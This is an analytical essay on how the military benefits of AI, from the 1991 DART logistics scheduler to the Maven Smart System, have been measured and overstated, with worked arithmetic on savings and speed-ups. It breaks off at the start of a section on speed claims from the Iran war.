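# How the Military Payoffs of AI Have Been Measured and Exaggerated

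## What a military payoff is and what would show one

Armed forces have used software called artificial intelligence since at least the early 1990s, first to schedule transport, later to pick out vehicles in drone video, and most recently to summarize reports and draft plans. Officials, contractors and researchers often make payoff claims, which credit the software with a specific benefit, such as money or staff saved, more targets struck or fewer mistakes. Legislators hear these claims when they vote on budgets, and analysts use them to forecast which armies will adopt AI and whether rival powers will race for it. The evidence for these claims ranges from careful comparisons to a remark in a speech.

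The claims also cover different technologies. Rule-based planners and schedulers, the main kind in the 1990s, search for a plan that fits facts and rules people wrote down in advance, such as how many tons a ship holds or how many ships a port can unload in a day. DART, the logistics scheduler that US planners used around the Gulf War, is the best-known example. Computer vision came into wide military use in the late 2010s. A neural network learns from large numbers of images that people have labeled, then marks objects in new images. It can miss objects or mark ones that are not there. Language models, the newest kind, learn from huge collections of text to write replies to requests. They can condense a long report in seconds, but they can also state falsehoods confidently.

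Most military uses of these kinds of AI are decision-support systems, meaning software that gathers and ranks information or options for people who then decide. They have little else in common, so what a scheduling program saved in 1991 is weak evidence for what a language model will save now.

### From input to strategic result

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, sorts program measures into inputs (staff and resources), activities (what the program does and how much), outputs (its direct products or services) and outcomes (the results of those products or services). Assessing a war requires a fifth category, the strategic result, which is a change in the course or settlement of the conflict.

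An air strike from before the era of AI targeting illustrates all five, and *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) gives its timeline. At about 2 p.m. on April 7, 2003, during the US invasion of Iraq, someone supposedly spotted Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighborhood. At 2:48 commanders re-routed a B-1 bomber, and by 3 p.m. there was a large crater at the target. The inputs were the bomber, its crew and bombs, the tip and the headquarters staff. The activities were checking the report, picking an aircraft and sending it. The output was a strike on the chosen spot within an hour of the sighting, which is fast. The intended outcome was Saddam Hussein's death, but American soldiers captured him alive in December. The strategic result the United States wanted, the fall of his government, came two days after the strike, when Baghdad fell to ground troops already in the city.

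The output was excellent, but it produced no outcome, and the strategic result came about in another way. An observer who saw only a very fast strike and then a fallen regime could easily have reported that the strike caused the regime's fall.

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* makes this distinction. Measures of performance track whether friendly forces carried out a task, such as flying a hundred combat sorties. Measures of effectiveness track a change in the situation, such as a weapons factory that delivers nothing to the enemy for at least 48 hours. The manual does not accept even "fifty percent of enemy armor" destroyed as a useful measure unless planners can explain why that share matters to the objective. It also warns that numbers can "take on a life of their own" and gives an example from the 1991 Gulf War. Early strikes on key points of Iraq's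 electrical grid cut off the power with little destruction. Later in the campaign, American aircraft destroyed many generating plants anyway, in part because the usual measurements showed that Iraq still had plenty of generating capacity. The extra destruction added nothing to the effect planners wanted, and it hampered civilian recovery after the war.

### Baseline, counterfactual and attribution

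Every payoff claim is a comparison, even when the speaker mentions only one side. The baseline is the earlier or alternative way of doing the work that a system is compared with. The counterfactual is what would have happened in the same circumstances without the system. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so the baseline stands in for it, and the comparison is only as good as the match between the baseline's circumstances and those in which the system was used. The best baseline is a similar team that works on the same problem with the same data but without the system. A before-and-after comparison within one unit is weaker because other things change in the meantime, and a comparison with a different war is weaker still.

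The counterfactual for the 2003 strike is fairly easy to judge, and easier than most. Without the strike, Baghdad would almost certainly have fallen on the same day.

Attribution means deciding how much of a gain came from the AI and how much from other changes made at the same time. Suppose a headquarters takes 60 minutes to prepare a strike, with staff copying data by hand between separate computers. It then buys a platform that puts all the data on one screen and includes AI that spots targets, and the job takes 15 minutes, a quarter of the time. To find out how much the AI contributed, someone has to time the job on the new platform with the AI switched off. If that takes 20 minutes, the shared screen saved 40 minutes and the AI saved five. Even this split is incomplete, because the parts may depend on each other. An AI that finds targets faster might have been useless on the old computers,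 for example. But without that third measurement there is no basis for dividing the gain, and payoff claims rarely include it.

It is hard to show results even for civilian programs, which have no enemy trying to make them fail. GAO's *Program Evaluation* (2002) examined civilian programs that try to change behavior by spreading information, and found that delayed effects and outside influences were among the main obstacles to showing results. Surveys and explicit models of how a program should work helped with most of the difficulties, but evaluators rarely dealt with the outside factors.

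### The kill chain

Many of the best-known recent claims concern the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. The wording goes back to October 1996, when General Ronald Fogleman, then the US Air Force chief of staff, predicted that it would become possible early in the next century to "find, fix or track, and target" anything moving on the earth's surface. As Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) recounts, "engage" and "assess" joined the slogan later. The U.S. Air Force manual describes the six steps this way:

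- **Find.** Sensors detect something that may be a target. Commanders should already have told the collectors what to look for.
- **Fix.** Staff point more sensors at the object to confirm what it is and where it is, precisely enough to strike, and they estimate how long it will stay vulnerable.
- **Track.** Sensors keep a continuous watch on it. If they lose it, staff go back to fixing it, and perhaps to finding it.
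- **Target.** Staff choose the effect they want and the weapon to produce it. They check the no-strike list, the rules of engagement, the law of war and the likely harm to civilians, and they obtain approval. This can be the longest step.
- **Engage.** Staff confirm that the target is hostile and send the order to the crew, who carry it out.
- **Assess.** Sensors collect evidence of what the strike did, and staff compare it with what they wanted and decide whether to strike again.

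The steps overlap. An armed drone that spots a target with its own camera can find and fix it almost at once, and staff can do much of the target step's paperwork during tracking.

The relevant measure is end-to-end time, the time the whole process takes rather than one step in it. In Baghdad, 48 minutes of the hour between the sighting and the strike passed before anyone re-routed the bomber. A bomber that flew the last leg twice as fast would have saved six minutes, a tenth of the total. In general, if a step takes up a share *s* of the total time and becomes *k* times as fast, the whole process takes (1 − *s*) + *s*/*k* of its former time. If the step's share is one fifth, as the last leg's was, even making it instant saves only a fifth of the total. The hour also excludes the assess step, which went on for months because nobody could establish whether the man was dead.

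Speed also brings risks. According to the Air Force, staff with less time to coordinate are more likely to hit their own side or civilians, strike the same target twice, use a weapon badly suited to the job, or pull aircraft away from more important planned missions. A shorter kill chain is an output, and whether it is also a payoff depends on how much added risk the force had to accept to get it.

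### Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

Project Maven is a Pentagon program that began in 2017 to bring AI to military users. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company, then became the main contractor. One product of the project is the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform, which US commands use to combine intelligence and manage targeting. The project also includes other work, notably the models that recognize targets in imagery and feed their results into the platform. People often use "Maven" for both the project and the platform, so a claim about "Maven" may concern an image-recognition model, a whole command platform, or both.

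During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Each kind of sensor also tended to have its own data format and terminal, and analysts sometimes carried printouts from one terminal to another. The Maven Smart System was a response to these problems and puts the sources on a single map. The version at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, by the journalist Katrina Manson's count. Vision models draw a yellow box around a possible target in a satellite image or drone feed, and an analyst accepts or rejects the label. A user can then select the target, compare the aircraft or other weapons nearby, order the strike and watch the result in the same software.

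Set against the kill chain, with the middle column following CSIS and the right-hand column the U.S. Air Force manual, the division of labor looks roughly like this:

| Step | What the platform offers | What remains for staff and crews |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Vision models mark possible targets in imagery | Deciding what to look for |
| Fix | One map combines video, radar, signals and documents | Confirming identity and exact position |
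| Track | Live feeds on the same screen | Keeping a sensor on the target |
| Target | An algorithm proposes and ranks weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel | Legal checks, estimates of civilian harm, approval |
| Engage | The user sends the order from the same screen | Confirming that the target is hostile, then flying or firing |
| Assess | Feeds of the strike's effects | Judging whether the strike achieved its purpose |

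The platform is used in every step, but it relies on machine learning mainly in the first two. Its ranking of weapons by distance and fuel is more like the scheduling software of the 1990s, and much of the rest is well-built software for moving data.

All US combatant commands use Maven, and the Pentagon is extending it beyond targeting to logistics, readiness, supply chains and budgeting, according to Defense One's September 2026 report *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*. In March 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg wrote that Maven would become a program of record, a US military program with its own approved line in the defense budget.

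Claude, Anthropic's language model, was added later; the vision models draw the boxes. Palantir connects language models to the platform through a layer called the Artificial Intelligence Platform, and in November 2024 it announced a partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude onto classified networks through that layer. Analysts can then ask questions in plain English, run analyses over documents they upload, and build assistants for particular jobs. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that such models can also look for patterns across thousands of detections and help work out possible courses of action. Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan, a serving Air Force officer, describes Claude as a "reasoning layer" in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. Scientific American describes its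 role more modestly, saying that Claude summarizes information and cannot pull a trigger.

Claude was part of the Maven Smart System only briefly. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to accept contract language allowing "any lawful use" of the model, which would have removed its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk. In March a Marine Corps colonel told Rozouvan and Barton (*US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*) that the Marines would use the platform without Claude. By September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had said that all the Maven work moved to other models "months ago" (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A payoff claim about Maven therefore needs a date, because the system has used different models at different times.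 The Army exercises of 2023 and 2024 that made its reputation took place before the Anthropic partnership. Commanders reportedly used it with Claude in the Iran war, and later results were produced with other companies' models.

### How a claim becomes exaggerated

Exaggeration in this field usually comes from stretching a true statement, and outright invention is rare. Five kinds of stretching are common.

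*Some claims treat an output as an outcome.* Brennan's article opens with the number of targets that US forces struck in Iran, then moves to the commander's statement that the campaign had achieved its military objectives. Both may be true, but they don't show that the strikes achieved the objectives, let alone that AI did. On a smaller scale, CSIS describes how the platform lets users move quickly between sources and check labels, and concludes that it can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". The interface makes the speed plausible, but somebody would have to grade a sample of decisions to know whether their quality held up.

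*The baseline is missing or weak.* "Faster" is meaningless without a stated comparison. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, compares the Maven Smart System with a time when staff moved detections by hand through eight or nine separate systems. Almost any decent integrated software would be faster than that. A buyer needs a harder comparison, with the best ordinary software the Pentagon could have bought for the same money.

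*AI gets the credit for the gains of a whole system.* Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalls that before the new tools, analysts spent nearly all their time collecting data and almost none analyzing it. If so, a large part of the gain comes from having the data in one place. People and procedures also change. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a case study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives sensible reasons for the results the Army's 18th Airborne Corps got with the Maven platform, hardly any of which is a property of AI: leaders who understood technology, operations and contracting, engineers who worked alongside soldiers, flexible contracts, and constant revision of the software.

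*A demonstration is read as combat performance.* The results that CSET studied came from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises, but its researchers introduce the case as a story of people who came together "to create a meaningful advantage on the battlefield". An exercise can show that a staff is able to do something, but not how the same staff will do when the enemy jams the links, hides, or plants decoys. Vendors' videos are even further from combat. In 2023 Palantir published a demonstration in which an analyst asked an AI assistant about the battlefield and received plans of action. CSIS notes that the video illustrated planned features.

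*Qualifiers get lost when figures are repeated.* Palantir claims that Maven's user base has doubled every six months, and the system reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS writes that these figures imply roughly 80,000 current users, after two doublings in a year. The arithmetic is reasonable and the article shows it, but the estimate is extrapolated from a vendor's growth rate and an unconfirmed count. A later writer could easily report it as the actual number of people who use Maven.

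### Who does the measuring

Most of the public numbers come from people with a stake in them. Program offices know their systems best and hold the data, but they also need next year's budget. Stanley, whose office runs the Maven Smart System, said it replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Michael told reporters that military users on Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model. He may well be right, but the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court at the time, and users' preference for a model doesn't show that they do their work better with it.

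Vendors can gain sales by reporting good results and risk losing contracts by reporting bad ones. In October 2026 Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, told CBS that the Pentagon's move away from Claude had not hampered operations. Belfiore (2026), in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, points out that Sankar was speaking as a contractor to the US military. The switch could have provided a rare test of how much the choice of model mattered. Comparing the same tasks before and after it, with the rest of the platform held constant, would have given better evidence than an assurance in an interview.

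Users have no product to sell, and they notice what fails. But they compare from memory, and their superiors may have staked their reputations on the tool. One US official, speaking anonymously, told Vincent of ordering a team to run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. After an order like that, the number of users reflects obedience as much as usefulness. Another anonymous official, who found a private subscription at home far more productive than the government's tools, warned the department to "not oversell where we are in the AI journey".

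Operational testers try equipment under realistic conditions before a force depends on it. In the Pentagon, this is the job of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an office that Congress created in 1983 and that reports to both Congress and the defense secretary. Its staff gain nothing from a sale, but the office depends on the department for money and people. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its staff cut by about half.

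Outside monitors, such as journalists, think tanks and groups that count civilian casualties, are freer to publish unwelcome findings but see much less. CSIS's account of the Maven Smart System, one of the fullest in public, draws on official demonstrations, Manson's interviews and unpublished Palantir documents, and researchers who depend on that kind of access can lose it. Auditors can demand records that outsiders never see, but they usually arrive late and look more at management than at combat. In April 2025 GAO examined the Pentagon's wider effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the services, of which Maven is now a core part. It found that the department had not set concrete goals for the effort or tracked progress toward them, and had only limited awareness of the lessons from its own experiments.

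## Money saved: the Gulf War scheduler said to have repaid thirty years of AI research

The boldest claim about military AI and money is more than thirty years old. It concerns DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, which American transport planners began to use during the buildup to the 1991 Gulf War. DART supposedly saved so much that it repaid everything the Pentagon's research agency had spent on AI over three decades. (The agency has gone back and forth between the names ARPA and DARPA, and DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, is the current one.)

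### Return, avoided cost and usefulness

A financial return is the money an investment brings in beyond its cost, as a share of that cost. If an army spends $10 million on software and its transport bill falls by $15 million as a result, the return is 50 percent. An avoided cost is money the army would have spent without the software. It can be just as real, but someone has to estimate it because accounts don't record spending that never happened. Usefulness is broader than either. A planner who can test ten schedules in an evening instead of one has a better tool, even if the transport bill doesn't fall.

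Armed forces earn no revenue, so a claim that military software "paid back" an investment is nearly always a claim about avoided cost. In the Gulf War, it isn't clear who would have kept the savings. Allied governments contributed about $54 billion toward a war that cost, by the Pentagon's count, about $61 billion, so a cheaper deployment might have saved them as much as it saved the United States.

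The claim about DART is true only if

*a* × *S* ≥ *R*

where *R* is what DARPA spent on AI research, *S* is the cost that DART avoided, and *a* is the share of that saving that belongs to AI and not to the other things DART brought with it. A serious payback claim would state all three.

### Planning a deployment in 1990

US Transportation Command, at Scott Air Force Base in Illinois, plans how American forces and their supplies get overseas. In 1990 its planners worked from large databases known as TPFDDs, for "time-phased force deployment data". According to *Using Spoken Language to Facilitate Military Transportation Planning* (1991), by Bates, Ellard and colleagues, each record covers a unit, which can be a single person or something larger than a battalion. The record divides the unit's journey into three legs, from home to a port of embarkation, from there to a port near the war, and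 on to the final destination. It also gives dates, such as when the unit will be ready to load, the earliest and latest days it may reach the far port, and the day the commander needs it in place. The developers worked with an unclassified copy that held about 20,000 cargo records and 9,000 unit records.

Staffs prepared these databases in peacetime for hypothetical wars. When a real crisis came, they took the nearest plan and altered it. Then they had to check whether the available ships and aircraft could carry everything by the required dates without overloading a port. Several computer simulations, including RAPIDSIM (the Rapid Intertheater Deployment Simulator), could estimate this. But the simulations were poorly connected to the databases, and planners depended on a central computer staff to run them.

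The best description of how planners worked before DART comes from the people who built it. In *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description*, Berliner, Thacker and McCormack (1992) write that planners often took days to change a plan in response to a simulation. Creating or modifying the database for a plan often took longer than the crisis it was meant for. The tools gave rough estimates at best, and only people with long experience could use them.

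### What DART did

DART put the whole job on a workstation in the planner's office. The planner loaded a movement database from the military's planning network into a relational database, which stores records in linked tables. She could then search the records by any field, for example to find every unit leaving one port for one destination. A window like a spreadsheet showed each movement as a row of horizontal bars, one for each leg. The length of a bar showed how many days the leg took, and its color showed whether the unit went by land, sea or air.

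From there she could edit the plan, using one tool to change a unit's ports and dates, another to change how many ships and aircraft were available on which days, and a third to merge neighboring ports into a single imaginary port, which simplified the simulation. Then she ran RAPIDSIM, or a variant of it, and DART displayed the results on maps and graphs, including each port's workload against its capacity and the share of the force that had arrived by each day.

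If the simulation showed an armored brigade arriving nine days late because its port was full, the planner could send the brigade through another port, find more ships, or make a less urgent unit wait, and then run the simulation again. Under the old arrangement, each attempt might have taken days.

Berliner and colleagues write that DART's planning functions "are not new capabilities", since planners already carried out all the major ones on other systems to some extent. They blame the shortcomings of the old tools mainly on the Pentagon's slow procurement, which had kept planners from getting technology that businesses and universities already used. They list DART's major benefits as modern workstation hardware, an open architecture, a graphical interface, a set of integrated planning functions on the user's own machine, and a modern relational database. None of the five is an AI technique.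 They also credit the faster turnaround to a group of new systems that included DART and a transport model called JFAST. Berliner and colleagues worked for BBN, SRA and MITRE, three of the organizations that developed DART, and had good reason to stress its novelty, which makes their modest account more credible.

DART grew out of a DARPA program on knowledge-based planning and scheduling, and its developers describe "intelligent systems technologies" that help a planner ask what-if questions and find errors. Fikes and Garvey (2020), in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, a history of DARPA's work in the field, call DART the first major operational military deployment of AI. But they describe it as a combination of expert analysis routines and database management that checked the feasibility of plans people had written. Software that composes plans, which is more obviously intelligent,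 arrived later in the same program. BBN's *The Common Prototyping Environment* (1997) lists DART as the first of four demonstrations, and the second as the one featuring a plan-generation system.

### A prototype built during the crisis

Stephen Cross, then an Air Force major, proposed a DARPA initiative in crisis planning in May 1990. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August, and the deployment that followed, Operation Desert Shield, gave the project a customer with an urgent need. Developers did the most intensive work that fall. Transportation Command issued a concept of operations on October 30 and a functional specification on November 10.

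The software test plan, test report and users' manual are all dated November 16, 1990. SRA Corporation, which was part of the development team, prepared all three. In the references they compiled two years later, Berliner and colleagues listed "None" under "Risk Analysis Studies".

The shared date may mean only that SRA delivered its paperwork together after weeks of informal testing. The manual already existed in draft on November 9. Still, nobody outside the project had time to read the test plan before the test report was finished, and SRA was testing its own product. This was defensible in a crisis, for a prototype that experienced planners would check against their own judgment. But the tests could not have produced an estimate of money saved, because a software test establishes whether the program loads the data and runs the model, and any savings would have shown up months later in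 charter bills and flying hours.

The dates also limit how much DART can have saved. By November 16 the deployment had been under way for more than three months, all of it without DART. DART came in time for the second wave, which included the heavy armored units that President George H. W. Bush ordered from Germany to the Gulf in November. Transportation Command and European Command used it that winter. The developers held their first formal review with users on January 10, 1991, a week before the bombing began.

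Walter Kross, a former head of Transportation Command, said in Route Fifty's *Walter Kross, Flight Explorer's commander* (2001) that "we conducted the Desert Storm deployment using 286 processor technology", with very slow data links and no Internet. The 286 was a computer chip from the early 1980s. Kross was promoting a flight-tracking product when he said this, so he had some reason to make the past sound primitive. But his memory fits the documents. Most of the deployment ran on old equipment, and DART was a late addition at two headquarters.

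Sources give different figures for how much DART sped up planning. Bates and colleagues, writing in 1991, report that it cut routine plan analysis from three days to one. Their evidence is a personal communication from Edward Walker, who later wrote an account of DART with Cross. Berliner and colleagues say that turnaround fell from days to minutes. Fikes and Garvey, relying on a 2015 DARPA publication, say that feasibility estimates that used to take four days took hours. These figures may all be right, because they seem to cover different tasks. A planner could rerun a simulation in minutes and still need a full day to analyze a plan. Of the three tasks, analyzing a whole plan is the most relevant to the money saved, and it became three times as fast.

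### The versions of the claim

The earliest version of the payback story that can be dated with confidence is in the US Commerce Department's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* (1994). The department wrote that DART "solved the logistical nightmare" of moving American forces to the Saudi desert, and that this one application "reportedly more than offset" all the money ARPA had put into AI research in thirty years. It did not name the source of this claim or give amounts for the saving or the research spending.

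That document was almost certainly released in 1994, although the reference number usually cited for it, PB93-192409, looks like one from 1993. *US Commerce Department assesses the US artificial intelligence sector* (Charles, 1995) puts the release in August 1994, and the document includes market figures for the whole of 1993.

Two years later, *Smart Planning* (Tate 1996), the preface to a volume of research from the program that produced DART, credited the Commerce Department with stating that DART had paid back all US government investment in AI and knowledge-based systems over thirty years. The department had written only about ARPA's money, and had written "reportedly". The difference is substantial. By the department's own figures, the federal government funded about $150 million of AI research a year around 1990, and the whole Defense Department, of which ARPA was one part, accounted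 for about $125 million of it. Tate worked at the University of Edinburgh, which took part in the program. There is no sign that he meant to mislead anyone, and he may have summarized the sentence from memory or in haste.

In a 2002 article by Sara Hedberg about how DART came to be built, Victor Reis, DARPA's director during the war, said that DART had repaid the agency's AI spending within a few months. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig attribute the claim to DARPA itself in their widely used textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Another version, common online, is that DART had offset the spending by 1995.

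| Version | Whose AI spending | When DART repaid it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, 1994 | ARPA's, over 30 years | Not stated | "Reportedly" |
| Tate, 1996 | The whole US government's, over 30 years | During the Gulf campaign | The Commerce Department |
| Reis, in Hedberg's article, 2002 | DARPA's | Within a few months | His own statement |
| Russell and Norvig's textbook | DARPA's, over 30 years | Not stated | DARPA |
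| Common online version | DARPA's, over 30 years | By 1995 | Earlier retellings |

None of these versions comes with a calculation. If somebody at DARPA or Transportation Command once did one, the people who repeat the claim have not cited it. The versions also cover different periods, from a few months of wartime shipping to four years of wartime and peacetime planning. The costs in those periods differ, and a real calculation would have used a single period.

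Some retellings leave out the payback. A slide for an AI course at the National University of Singapore lists DART among the field's successes, next to the chess computer Deep Blue, because DART handled up to 50,000 vehicles, cargo items and people. That figure measures the size of the planning problem, which would have been the same without DART.

The Commerce Department was more exact about more modest systems. It estimated that a program for indexing Reuters news stories had saved more than $1.25 million in a recent year, and it wrote that the best AI systems save companies and the government "millions of dollars a year". If DART had saved hundreds of millions in one winter, it would have far exceeded those savings, and one would expect a figure.

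Reis himself did not mention DART in a long interview that DARPA (2007) recorded for its history, though he talked at length about the Gulf War. He described a computer simulation of a real tank battle, and infrared beacons that his staff designed and delivered in ten days to stop American aircraft from hitting American vehicles. He named the response to the war among the things he was proudest of, and credited earlier directors with stealth aircraft and the airborne radar JSTARS. He may have forgotten DART after sixteen years, but a single program that had paid for thirty years of research would be an odd thing to leave out.

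*Technology Transition* (DARPA 1997), the agency's review of its own successes, opens with the stealth fighter, JSTARS and precision-guided munitions as the agency's contributions to Desert Storm. DART is also missing from its list of more than seventy selected technologies that passed to military and other users, which includes items as different as the M16 rifle and a ball bearing. This is weaker evidence than Reis's silence, since the review treats information technology in a separate chapter.

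### Working the sum

A rough estimate of *R*, the research spending, shows how much the scheduler must have saved for the claim to be true. Most of the spending came in the later years. In 1983 DARPA committed $1 billion over ten years to the Strategic Computing Initiative, which Fikes and Garvey describe as an effort to "create machine intelligence" for an autonomous Army vehicle, a fighter pilot's assistant and a naval battle management system. Spread evenly, that is $100 million a year, or $600 million for 1983 to 1988. Adding three years at the Commerce Department's figure of $125 million a year brings the total to $975 million by the end of 1991.

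That is probably too much for those nine years, because not all of the Strategic Computing money went to AI and DARPA was not the only part of the Defense Department that paid for AI research. If only half of it counts, the total is about $490 million. But it leaves out everything before 1983. Those budgets were small, even though a 1965 dollar was worth more than four 1991 dollars. In the 1960s Project MAC, a large DARPA-funded computing project at MIT, spent roughly a third of its $2.3 million a year on AI, or less than $800,000.

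DARPA's total budget gives a rough upper limit on its AI spending. The agency put its spending over 39 years at about $50 billion in 1997 dollars. *Strategic Computing at DARPA*, a 1985 assessment in *Communications of the ACM*, reported that the agency had historically given about 10 percent of its budget to computer science. That would be $5 billion over the 39 years, or about $3.8 billion over thirty. AI was only part of computer science, so spending on it should be well below that. One billion dollars is a reasonable working estimate, with half a billion as a low estimate and $3.8 billion as a very high one.

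The planners' time that DART saved could not have repaid thirty years of AI research. If DART saved a team of ten people two days on every plan, and each person cost $300 a day, it saved $6,000 a plan. The team would have had to analyze about 167,000 plans to save $1 billion. Savings that large would have had to come from the deployment itself.

The prices here are round assumptions for illustration. If a chartered cargo ship cost $25,000 a day, $1 billion would have paid for 40,000 ship-days. To save that much in the little over 100 days between mid-November and the end of the fighting, DART would have had to reduce the number of ships in use by nearly 400 throughout. The sealift used somewhat more than 200 at its peak. If a round trip by a heavy transport aircraft cost $500,000, DART would have had to save 2,000 round trips, or about twenty a day.

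A shorter war is a more plausible source of savings. The war's $61 billion, spread over the roughly 200 days from the first deployments to the ceasefire, comes to about $300 million a day. At that rate, DART needed to shorten this period by three to four days to repay the research. The average overstates the savings from each day, though, because much of the money went on munitions, equipment and transport that the United States would have paid for anyway. If a third of the cost depended on the war's length, DART needed to save about ten days.

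So far, all of DART's savings have been credited to AI. The table shows how much DART would have had to save in total to repay the research if AI deserves only part of the credit, for three estimates of the research spending.

| Research spending to repay | AI gets all the credit | AI gets half | AI gets a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion | $10 billion |
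| $3.8 billion | $3.8 billion | $7.6 billion | $38 billion |

Nobody measured how much of the savings came from DART's expert routines. That would have required a trial in which the same planners used the same workstations, database and graphs without those routines. Judging by the benefits that DART's own developers chose to list, crediting the routines with half of the savings looks generous.

### The best case for the claim

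The strongest argument for the claim, and a plausible one, is that the scheduler saved time. By early 1991 the United States had about half a million people in the Gulf, and keeping them there was very expensive. The ground attack did not begin until February 24, after armored units from Germany had finished arriving and moved into position. If a planner had noticed in December that two divisions were heading for the same crowded port, and fixed the problem that afternoon, the coalition could have saved several days. That might have been worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

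Nobody who repeats the payback claim has identified a port, a convoy or a date that changed because of DART. The bombing began two days after a deadline that the United Nations had set in November, and faster planning could not have moved that deadline. The date of the ground attack depended on the progress of the bombing, the weather and diplomacy, as well as on the arrival of the last tanks. Faster analysis also helps only if the data are good, and Berliner and colleagues expected that easier access to the movement databases would show that they needed to be more accurate and consistent.

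There is a second argument for comparing one program's savings with the cost of thirty years of unrelated research, odd as the comparison looks. Reis told DARPA that if the Defense Department's technology spending were an investment portfolio, DARPA would be the part invested in new companies, with high risk and high payoff. Such an investor expects most investments to fail and judges the fund by whether the winners cover the losses. It is reasonable to judge DARPA the same way, and so to ask whether DART's savings covered the cost of the other research. But a venture investor can measure a winner's value by its sale price, and DART has no sale price.

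The third argument would raise AI's share of the credit. The Commerce Department held that AI research in the 1960s and 1970s was directly responsible for windowing, spreadsheets and e-mail, among other things. If so, DART's graphical interface was itself a product of AI research, and *a* should be much larger than the list of benefits suggests. Some of that history is sound, and DARPA's money did a great deal for interactive computing in general. By 1990, though, any office could buy a workstation with windows and a relational database. Without DART, the Pentagon could have bought ordinary modern software promptly, and compared with that, most of the interface's value came from getting past a slow procurement system. DARPA deserves credit for doing so within a few months during a crisis, but it earned that credit by how it worked with its users, and would deserve it even if the software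 had contained no AI.

Reis may also have seen an internal estimate that was never published, since he had run the agency and dealt directly with senior Pentagon officials. That possibility is a reason to look for the estimate in the archives, but it does not justify repeating the number.

DART may well have repaid its own cost. Tate put the research funds for the whole planning program, over three phases from 1989 to 1998, at about $66 million, and DART was only its first product. To repay even the entire $66 million, at the prices assumed above, DART would have needed to save 132 round-trip flights, or about twelve days of waiting for each of 220 ships. Better plans could plausibly have done that in a deployment of that size, and Transportation Command and other headquarters valued DART enough to keep using it after the war. Repaying thirty years of AI research would have taken about fifteen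 times as much, and AI would have had to get all of the credit for the savings.

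## Time and staff saved

Claims about speed should be easier to check than claims about money, because anyone can time a job with and without the software. The result depends, though, on which steps are timed. DART's developers reported that turnaround fell from days to minutes, but they were timing one task in the long process of moving an army overseas.

People often confuse three measures: the time one step takes, the time the whole process takes, and the pace of a campaign, which is how much a force gets done in a day or a week. Greatly speeding up one step can shorten the whole process only slightly and leave the pace of the campaign unchanged.

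### The bottleneck formula

The formula given earlier for a faster step in the kill chain yields the share of the old time that remains. Turned upside down, and with new letters, it yields the overall speed-up:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the total time that the step used to take, and *s* is how many times faster the step has become. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors.

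Suppose a headquarters needs six hours to plan and launch a strike and spends three of them gathering data from separate systems. New software gathers the data in three seconds. That step is now 3,600 times as fast, but with *p* at one half, the whole process is only about twice as fast. An official could truthfully quote either number. The other three hours are now the bottleneck, and improving the software further would be almost pointless because even gathering the data instantly would save only three more seconds.

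The table gives the overall speed-up for steps that took up different shares of the original time.

| Share of the time the step took | Step becomes 10 times faster | Step becomes 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 97% | 7.9 | 32 |

The 97 percent in the last row is the share of their time that analysts used to spend collecting data, as Drew Cukor recalled it in a CSIS report. If software did all the collecting instantly, an analyst could do 33 times as much analysis. But Cukor's figure was an offhand estimate from memory, and a small change in it greatly changes the maximum gain. If the true share was 90 percent, the maximum would be ten times as much analysis.

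Software has also had the most trouble with the remaining 3 percent. At a forum in November 2026, Paul Damchik, a senior technical adviser in Army intelligence, praised automated target recognition for taking a "huge burden" off analysts, but said that automated analysis "doesn't exist today" (Mitchell, 2026, *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*).

Larger claimed speedups require even larger values of *p*. CSIS repeats an anonymous official's estimate, from Manson's book on Project Maven, that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. If the two gains multiply, targeting is 50 times faster. For the whole process to be that much faster, the steps the software doesn't speed up, including legal review and the commander's decision, must have taken less than 2 percent of the original time, or less than six minutes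 of a five-hour process.

The formula assumes that each step starts after the previous one ends. If the aircraft is already on its way while staff gather data, gathering the data faster may not bring the strike forward. The formula can also understate the time saved, because speeding up one step can shorten later ones. If staff find a launcher in three seconds, it has had no time to drive off and nobody has to search for it again. Measuring the actual time saved requires timing the whole process.

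Because many targets move through the process at once, the pace of a campaign depends on the slowest stage. If staff can approve 80 targets an hour but the available aircraft can strike 30, the force strikes 30, and faster approval only lengthens the queue of targets waiting to be struck.

### Two speed claims from the Iran war

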